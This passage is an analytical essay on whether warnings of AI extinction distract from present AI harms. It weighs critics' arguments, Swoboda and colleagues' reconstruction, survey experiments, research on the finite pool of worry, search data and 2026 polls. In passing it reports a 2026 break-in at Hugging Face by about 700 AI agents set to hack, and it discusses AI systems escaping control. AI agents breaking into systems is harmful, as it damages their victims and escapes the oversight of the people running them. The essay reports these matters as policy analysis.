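According to the distraction argument, warnings of catastrophe make regulators, journalists and researchers look less hard for the harms that AI already causes. This is a claim about cause and effect. Suppose software wrongly stops a woman's benefits in a month when the papers are full of warnings about extinction, and no journalist investigates. The warnings distracted from her case only if a journalist would have investigated it without them.

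### The critics' case in 2023

The argument reached a wide scientific audience in June 2023, when the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Swoboda and colleagues find two main complaints in it. The first is that talk of doom encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

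In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called for attention to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They thought "junk science" was misdirecting regulators. One example was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, which nobody outside the company could check because OpenAI would not disclose the data.

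Joy Buolamwini, who tested commercial face software with Timnit Gebru, makes a more limited argument in her book *Unmasking AI*. In an excerpt that AIPressRoom republished as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she objects to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones because this shifts money and legislators' attention toward the hypothetical ones. She does not oppose preventing deadly AI systems, and she supports the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. She adds that companies that claim to fear their own products could prove it by not releasing them.

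Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, suggest that warnings of catastrophe might obscure present injustice because catastrophe "sells too well" and makes a biased algorithm or a breach of privacy look trivial next to the end of humanity. They would start instead with the power of the large technology companies and work with the people whom AI harms. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* adds environmental damage to the neglected harms, and points out that nobody can be sure how large that damage is without data that are not public. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds that waiting for a threat to the most privileged people implies that threats to everyone else don't matter.

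### How warnings could distract

These critics have at least four mechanisms in mind, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The simplest way talk of catastrophe could obscure present injustice is by taking up limited attention. A front page has room for only a few stories and a parliamentary committee has time for only a few hearings, so a hearing on rogue machines may replace one on welfare software. Jecker and colleagues describe a slightly different effect, which depends on contrast. Compared with catastrophe, privacy violations could seem too small to act on, even if they got as much coverage as before.

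Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editorial by calling it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Both have led a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they have a stake in the matter, but their reply is a good one for individuals. The survey experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, support it. The reply is weaker for a committee that has to divide ten days of hearings between the two. Even then, the total attention given to AI harms may grow, since a warning about extinction could persuade a newspaper to hire an AI reporter who goes on to investigate wrongful arrests.

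Work on present harms can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis suggests. Price and Connelly give the example of algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones and may contribute to a mental health crisis. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. But a legislator who accepts this may still put off the current problems if their connection to catastrophe seems remote.

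The critics also suspect that companies prefer to discuss distant dangers. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, draws on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who observed that technologists focus on a future just around the corner and so avoid responsibility for the present. The victim of a wrongful arrest can sue, but nobody can disprove a prediction about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Burrell notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction soon after suggesting that regulation might make his company leave Europe. The proposed European rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI.

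Gebru made a similar charge in June 2023, saying that the people warning about extinction were the same ones investing heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a 2024 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, extends the charge to politicians, who can talk about future machines to distract from their failure to deal with present ones.

Altman's conduct fits Burrell's theory, but it would also fit a man who feared extinction and disliked copyright rules. And even if a company wants legislators to look away from discrimination, that doesn't prove they will.

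Warnings of catastrophe may also change who gets to speak. A committee studying whether a future model could escape control will probably invite people who build models, while one studying how benefits algorithms go wrong might invite a parent from the Dutch childcare affair. The number of hearings on AI could double and these parents could still go unheard, if the new hearings were all about future models.

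Talk of catastrophe could also obscure injustice by shifting blame from companies to machines. Burrell compares the signatories of the extinction statement to the Wizard of Oz, who told visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. If the power seems to lie in the machine, people may forget who owns it. Gebru told The Markup that describing language models as intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. The Nation's *The Real Reason to Be Nervous About AI* says that claims of machine "sentience" give corporations a way to escape responsibility, and suggests that this may be the greatest danger of such systems.

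The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much wording can matter. It is accurate to say that AI agents attacked a company, and equally accurate to say that OpenAI set the agents to hack and failed to keep them apart, but only the second description names anyone who could pay for the damage. Warnings of catastrophe need not obscure the companies' role, however. The open letter of 2023, for example, addressed its demands to the laboratories.

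### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' articles and interviews into a formal argument so that they could test it. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - (a) hype about AI and investment in it increase
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, and argue for regulating themselves
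   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
   - (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. It follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. For each proposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

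Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. But Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT's success could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither affected the other. This seems right, since investors could see that the product had an enormous number of users and hardly needed warnings about extinction to notice it.

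Executives are prominent in the debate too, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. On this view, AI executives are influential because they are rich and powerful, whatever they say about extinction. The comparison with tobacco is inexact, because an AI company can say a future model might be dangerous without admitting anything about the one it is selling, whereas a tobacco company that admitted its cigarettes caused cancer would have helped its customers sue.

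Swoboda and colleagues find only limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could have reason both to steer discussion towards the future and to silence its employees, since an employee's complaint about a particular product may harm it far more than a chief executive's remark about superintelligence.

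On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of existential risk increased, judging by Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritise removing biased and toxic material from training data, which would do nothing about a system that escapes control.

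Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute is one reason for caution about this finding. Another is that most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't cover what happened when the subject returned to the headlines in 2026.

A bigger problem is that their evidence, whatever its date, can't show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings of catastrophe. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 stories a month about biased algorithms, then 30 after ChatGPT appears and its coverage of AI expands. By the standard of search trends, there has been no distraction. But if the paper would have published 45 had its reporters not also been writing about extinction, the warnings displaced 15 stories a month. If it would have published only 25, they added five. Rising interest in AI ethics is compatible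 with both, so it counts against the crudest version of the argument, in which present harms vanish from view, but is little evidence for or against the subtler version, in which they get less attention than they otherwise would.

The reconstruction also omits part of the critics' argument. Its premise about executives touches on expertise, but the reply to it doesn't address the critics' point, because a list of professors, politicians and philanthropists can be much broader than a list of executives and still leave out everyone jailed because of a face recognition system. No premise covers the shift of responsibility from companies to machines.

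This matters because the reply that attention can grow doesn't work against these two mechanisms. A regulator could spend twice as many hours on a faulty system, hear only from engineers, and conclude that the model had behaved unpredictably and nobody was at fault. Swoboda and colleagues say they wanted a plausible version of a popular line of thought and were less concerned with what any particular critic had written. That is a reasonable aim, but their verdict applies only to the version they tested. The two mechanisms it leaves out are not established either, since the critics support them mostly with examples.

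### The exchanges of 2026

The dispute returned to the news on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that some of the field's most influential figures had been saying similar things for years, and Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

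An essay in the British magazine Prospect complained that journalists had hardly questioned the two men's authority. The prevailing assumption was that people who make the technology must know best. The essay quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which critics of the industry are ignored or introduced as sceptics. It argues that the real answer to the warnings concerns framing and has little to do with probabilities.

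That can't be the whole answer. If Hubinger's estimate were anywhere near correct, it would deserve front-page coverage no matter who had framed it, so anyone who calls the coverage excessive must believe the estimate is much too high. But Bender has a point about what Hubinger's job qualifies him to judge. Building language models gives a researcher good evidence about how they behave in tests, but much less about whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time or how an epidemic would spread. An estimate of extinction depends on those questions too.

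Coxon's resignation also doesn't fit well with two of the critics' mechanisms. He was attacking the companies, so his warning was hardly marketing for them, and he blamed the people who run them rather than their machines. Even so, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it. Burrell had suspected in 2023 that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, whereas Sacks suspected that they want regulation that shuts out competitors. Both may be right, since a company could want strict licences for newcomers and weak rules on discrimination. But if a theory about a company's motives fits both its support for regulation and its resistance to it, the theory needs better evidence than the company's public statements.

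Other critics focused on AI's use in war. In May 2026, when Elon Musk brought up a "Terminator" scenario in his lawsuit against OpenAI, The Intercept (2026) objected that such visions obscure technology companies' role in killing people today. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* made the same case after Coxon's resignation. Its main example is the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, another system tracked these people so that the military could bomb them when they were home with their families.

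In this example the danger comes from software that does exactly what its users want, so a test of whether it could escape human control would find nothing wrong. The example supports the critics' claim that a debate about runaway machines can miss something terrible. Yet the same article accepts that the researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering". It calls for nationalising AI companies and for an international non-proliferation system like the one for nuclear weapons, which is more than many people who fear extinction have asked for.

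The journalist Kelsey Piper has replied to the critics that their example of a neglected harm keeps changing, from algorithmic bias to swarms of AI agents and killer robots. She is partly right. Hanna and Bender's list in 2023 began with wrongful arrests and surveillance, while the articles in The Intercept and The Nation are mainly about weapons. But the change is less complete than Piper suggests, because Buolamwini was already writing about autonomous weapons in 2023. A new example also doesn't refute the critics' argument, since people may neglect both biased hiring software and automated killing.

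Piper's point is a stronger objection to the distinction critics draw between real and hypothetical harms. In 2023 an attack on a company by a large group of cooperating AI agents was hypothetical, but by the summer of 2026 it had happened. A critic who now lists agent swarms among present harms is including the kind of harm that earlier critics wanted policymakers to ignore.

Two other critics aimed the distraction argument at a different target. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Gebru told CNN that discussion of AI often drifts towards future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries, while discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies fade into the background. Gebru is partly worried about democracy, because officials who treat AI only as a matter of national security can take decisions about it out of public debate.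 This could happen even if nobody mentioned extinction, so some of the distraction that critics observe may come from competition with China.

Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in November for *Wharton's Mollick*. Mollick said that "obviously" people should worry about the apocalypse, but that it was "stealing all the attention" from about a thousand other things, including AI's effect on jobs, the damage it does to schools, and its potential to provide tutoring and improve health care. His view is far from the injustice framing. He worries as much about missed benefits as about harm, and he wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. So the distraction argument evidently doesn't depend on the view that AI's harms are old injustices. Mollick also complained that journalists rarely report what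 workers and managers think of AI ("It's all tech people talk"), which is close to Bender's complaint about expertise.

### The cost of dismissing a warning

People who take catastrophic risk seriously argue in turn that calling the danger hype leads others to overlook what new systems can do. In their essay, for example, Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives a stock answer to any question, and wrote that such systems cannot reason. A security manager who believed this in 2023 would have had little reason to prepare for the break-in at Hugging Face by some 700 agents three years later. It made no difference to the company whether the agents understood anything in a linguist's sense.

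Price and Connelly base the charge on a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one heart attack patient home is much worse than a wasted test. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather and recommended delaying the launch, but managers overruled them after pressure from NASA.

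They also suggest a rough standard for how safe AI should be. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or about one per 12 million flights. Price and Connelly round this to one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is a million times higher. Even if he exaggerated a thousandfold, the risk would still be 1,000 times the limit.

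The comparison is loose, because one figure is per flight and the other per decade. It is still a strong argument against dismissing the danger without investigation, as Price and Connelly accuse Nature's editors of doing, but a weaker argument for giving it public attention. A small group of specialists could keep checking for catastrophic risks without publicity, just as one manager who listened could have saved the Challenger's crew without a national debate.

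The Challenger case also raises the question of whom to count as an expert. The engineers had helped design the rockets and had data on how the seals behaved. Like them, Coxon was an insider who contradicted his employer, but nobody has comparable data on a superintelligent machine. Price and Connelly accept that the link between the experts and the feared technology is less direct for AI. Someone who has spent years investigating how agencies misuse software is also an expert on part of the problem, so Price and Connelly's advice to listen to experts doesn't answer Bender's objection.

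Critics have some good answers to the converse charge. Gebru told The Markup that people should describe whatever capabilities models have without calling the models intelligent. Someone following this advice can report that a program finds security flaws and breaks into computers, and can take precautions, without taking a view on whether it thinks. Critics could also say they were right to distrust claims about GPT-4 that OpenAI would not let anyone check. Some critics also discuss extreme misuse. Prospect's essay lists attacks on essential internet services and help with biological weapons among the real risks, though it doubts how practical the latter would be.

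Gebru's answer is the best of these, but it doesn't vindicate Hanna and Bender's essay. They not only asked for careful descriptions but also said flatly what such systems lacked, and that part of their case has aged badly. Still, the converse charge is a causal claim, like the distraction argument, and its supporters have not shown that anyone was less prepared in 2026 because of what critics wrote in 2023. Companies have many other reasons for weak security.

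### Measuring distraction

To find out whether warnings crowd out attention to present harms, researchers would have to estimate how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. One way is to compare similar newspapers. In the invented example, a newspaper's monthly stories about biased algorithms rose from 20 to 30. Suppose a similar paper that ran almost nothing about extinction went from 20 to 45. If the two were alike in other respects, the first paper would have run about 15 more of these stories a month without the warnings. But the papers may not be alike, because an editor who likes stories about extinction may never have cared much for stories about welfare software.

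Sudden events can help with this. Coxon presumably chose the date of his announcement without regard to how many discrimination cases were in the news that week. Researchers could count the stories about AI discrimination in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026 and compare the change with the same weeks in other years. They would need to continue the count for several months to tell whether missing stories were dropped or only delayed.

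Each mechanism needs its own evidence.

| Mechanism | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite attention | Stories, hearings and inspectors' hours spent on present harms, with and without prominent warnings of catastrophe | Present harms get as much time either way, or more |
| Firms' interest in distant dangers | What companies ask legislators for in private, and whether the legislators then weaken rules on present harms | Companies ask for the same rules in private as in public, or legislators ignore them |
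| Industry experts displacing affected people | The share of witnesses and quoted sources who have suffered harm from AI or represent people who have | The share stays the same when catastrophe is on the agenda |
| Responsibility shifted to machines | Whom people blame, and whom courts and regulators make pay, after different accounts of the same incident | The company is held equally responsible under each account |

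Some of this would be fairly easy to do. Witness lists for legislative hearings are often public, though private lobbying is much harder to observe. An experimenter could also give half of a group the short account of the Hugging Face break-in and the other half the long one, then ask both halves who should pay.

Even a clear fall in coverage would not show that the fall harmed anyone. The woman who lost her benefits needs somebody to restore them, and a newspaper story is only one way to make that happen. If a tribunal would have heard her appeal anyway, the missing story may have made little difference. But it may have cost her all the benefits she was owed if reporters were the only people likely to find the fault, as ProPublica's were with COMPAS.

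## How do warnings of catastrophe affect public concern?

If warnings of extinction make people care less about biased software and wrongful arrests, people who have just read such warnings should rate those harms as less serious than people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments are probably the most direct evidence so far on the distraction argument, though they cover only what individuals say they think.

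### The headline experiments

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research, and nobody took part in more than one study. The first study, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

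Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked only about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up two things. The second study therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

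The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
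| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that threshold by luck even if no headline affected anybody, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

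The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on beliefs about present harms were also increases, but only one, in Study 1, remained significant after the adjustment. In that study, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause harms such as bias.

The exception is Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. The fall was highly significant before the adjustment but narrowly missed the usual threshold afterwards. It fits the contrast effect that Jecker and colleagues suggested. However, it was not replicated in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category.

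A small contrast effect may well exist, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the data. Judging by its P value, Study 3's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Even in Study 2, the same headlines seemed to make present harms look more likely. If someone initially rated a harm's likelihood and impact at 7 each, the two changes would lower the product of the ratings from 49 to about 48.

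Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as greater worry about the present. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. The top of the scale may have been too low to show a difference, in which case we can infer little from the ratings about how people would weigh one danger against the other.

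The experiments have three main limits. Prolific's members are not a cross-section of the public, though Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than months of news, and the effect of repeated warnings could build up or wear off. The fieldwork also took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so headlines about machines out of control could only be predictions at the time.

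The most serious limit is that participants can rate every problem a 9, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which problems to address. The first study did ask people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly treats the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open how warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. On these broader effects, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

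A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the experiments as a refutation of the distraction argument. For the reasons above, that claim is too strong. The post is more persuasive about bias. It complains that Hoes announced the result on social media with a jibe about "sci-fi doom", but notes that any bias she had ran against the people her finding helped, those who warn of extinction.

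### Finite worry and finite attention

Psychologists studied a version of the distraction argument long before ChatGPT. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so growing fear of one threat reduces their fear of others. The hypothesis began as an explanation for why concern about the environment rises and falls. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts that worry about one threat increases worry about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both and calls the earlier evidence mixed.

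The COVID-19 pandemic was a good chance to test whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one, because a frightening threat arrived within weeks and researchers had already measured concern about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 percent thought COVID-19 was.

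Public discussion changed far more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" in the sample Evensen and colleagues collected fell from 0.145 percent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found an even steeper drop on Facebook in the United States. Links about climate change fell from 0.25 percent of all the links people shared in a day to 0.05 percent as the pandemic spread. The number of climate links also fell, so an increase in other posts doesn't fully explain the drop. Sharing recovered for a while that autumn, during record wildfires.

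*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) combines measurements of attention and worry from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Their conclusion is more convincing because one of them, Elke Weber, introduced the finite pool of worry in earlier work.

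Some evidence, however, suggests that a new threat can reduce concern about an existing one. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, so a threat may displace concern about others mainly while it is new.

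Spisak and colleagues also suggest that people may tell a pollster they are concerned because it sounds good, then hardly engage with the subject. If so, the steady worry about climate change in surveys partly reflected what people thought they should say, and the Facebook data are a better record of what they cared about. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could have the same problem, since few participants would want to tell a researcher that discrimination hardly matters.

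If AI follows the pattern of the pandemic, people who hear warnings of extinction will be as troubled by wrongful arrests as before, but they will read and share fewer stories about them. That would be consistent with both the experiments and the critics' complaint.

The comparison with COVID-19 and climate change probably exaggerates the danger. COVID-19 closed schools and killed people's relatives, which affected people more directly than a warning about future AI can. It was also a separate subject from the climate, whereas extinction and discrimination are both covered as stories about AI. A reader who follows a link about extinction may find a story about discrimination on the same page, and an editor may assign both to the same reporter. Researchers therefore have to measure attention to AI directly.

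### Search traffic and grants in 2023

Grunewald's 2023 analysis, on which Swoboda and colleagues relied, was an early attempt to do so. It is mainly of historical interest now, since it covers only the months after that spring's open letter and extinction statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people who worry about extinction, but complained that both sides had made confident claims without looking at data.

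Grunewald examined government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics researchers, funding, and a parallel with environmentalism. Grunewald noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November looked less balanced. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald considered this weak evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns, because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

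Several prominent critics of warnings about AI catastrophe, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the warnings. Funders also kept supporting such critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say how many years the money would cover.

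These grants are evidence against the fear that money would disappear at once. They can't show much about longer-term effects, because a foundation may take months to approve a grant and longer to change its priorities. They also don't show what the same organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

For Google searches, Grunewald did try to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The difficulty is that ChatGPT made people search more for everything to do with AI, so searches for "AI ethics" and for extinction could rise together without affecting each other. The analysis therefore used a simple causal model, which amounts to this:

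interest in a topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + other influences

Here b is the number of standard deviations by which searches for the topic change when searches for existential risk rise by one standard deviation and general interest in AI stays the same. The last column of the table shows the actual change in searches from the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings to the months after the warnings.

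| Search topic | Estimated effect b (95% interval) | Actual change in searches |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | 0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

Grunewald considers most of the effects indistinguishable from zero, with copyright the one possible exception among present harms. But the interval for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero. Searches for both topics rose considerably in absolute terms, though by the model's estimates they would have risen more without the interest in extinction.

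Neither these two figures nor the positive ones support strong conclusions. Grunewald calls the evidence weak because the model probably omits other causes. It assumes that the other influences on searches for extinction are unrelated to the other influences on searches for the topic. If a war filled the news for a week, both kinds of search would fall, and the estimate would wrongly show interest in extinction increasing interest in bias. Many people also search for copyright because of music or films. The result for Bender is weak because journalists covering the extinction statement needed someone to dispute it, and she was well known for doing so. Readers may have looked her up without learning about anyone an algorithm had harmed.

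The comparison with environmental concerns supports neither side of the AI debate as clearly as each tends to assume. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that concern about the future climate has drawn effort away from reducing it. Grunewald found that pollution had fallen in richer countries but stayed terrible in poorer ones. Several explanations fit this pattern, and Grunewald concluded that each case has to be examined in detail. Grunewald also came to think that distraction was the wrong thing to argue about, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how much attention each deserved. That seems too hopeful, since two editors could both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still need to know whether another front-page story about it would displace an investigation into welfare software.

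### Which messages make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked worldwide Google searches until September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" then soared, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The comparison is rough, since search figures are volatile and people may be more likely to Google some concerns than others. Still, it suggests that the news of Raine's death raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction had.

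On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which subjects would move people to act. Three messages each covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids the main weakness of ratings, which is that people can give every problem a high score.

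Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-to-last with most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with older people and Trump voters, so warnings of catastrophe don't always fail.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but as the researchers admit, nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

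The people who ran the test came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they had an interest in it because they wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. But they did not set out to belittle the risk of extinction. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they admit that others in the AI safety community will find the result counterintuitive.

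A more practical weakness is the small number of messages. One of the three on mental health, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, mental health would have scored around the average. A different writer might also have raised the score for existential risk, but that theme did poorly in nearly every group, so a complete reversal is unlikely. The method also only compares messages with each other, so it can't show that a message about jobs would get anyone to write to Congress.

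The result is awkward for both camps. Warnings of extinction can't do much to distract the public if they hardly engage it, though they may still distract legislators and journalists, whose job is to follow such things. But inequality, the theme closest to the injustice framing, was also among those that people tended to choose as least persuasive. It did best with people aged 25 to 34. Threats to respondents' own jobs or to children were persuasive. The test had no theme on discrimination or wrongful accusation, so we can't tell from it how the harms that critics most often mention would have fared.

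Trippenbach and colleagues fear extinction, but they want campaigners to talk less about it and more about jobs and children. Campaigners would then use the resulting public pressure to win safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which could also guard against catastrophe. Critics who see AI harms as a sign of existing injustice might welcome the audits but still distrust an alliance that uses a grieving family's story for somebody else's larger purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues worry instead that public anger will produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

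### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

The warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a wide audience, and several pollsters questioned Americans soon afterwards. Their results can look contradictory. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

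Both polls can be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent may be very concerned but still not call the risk high, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Campaigners can therefore quote the first poll, and sceptics the second, when they argue about whether most Americans fear for the species. The second is more useful here because its questions about several dangers used the same terms.

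| Danger from the growth of AI | Americans who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
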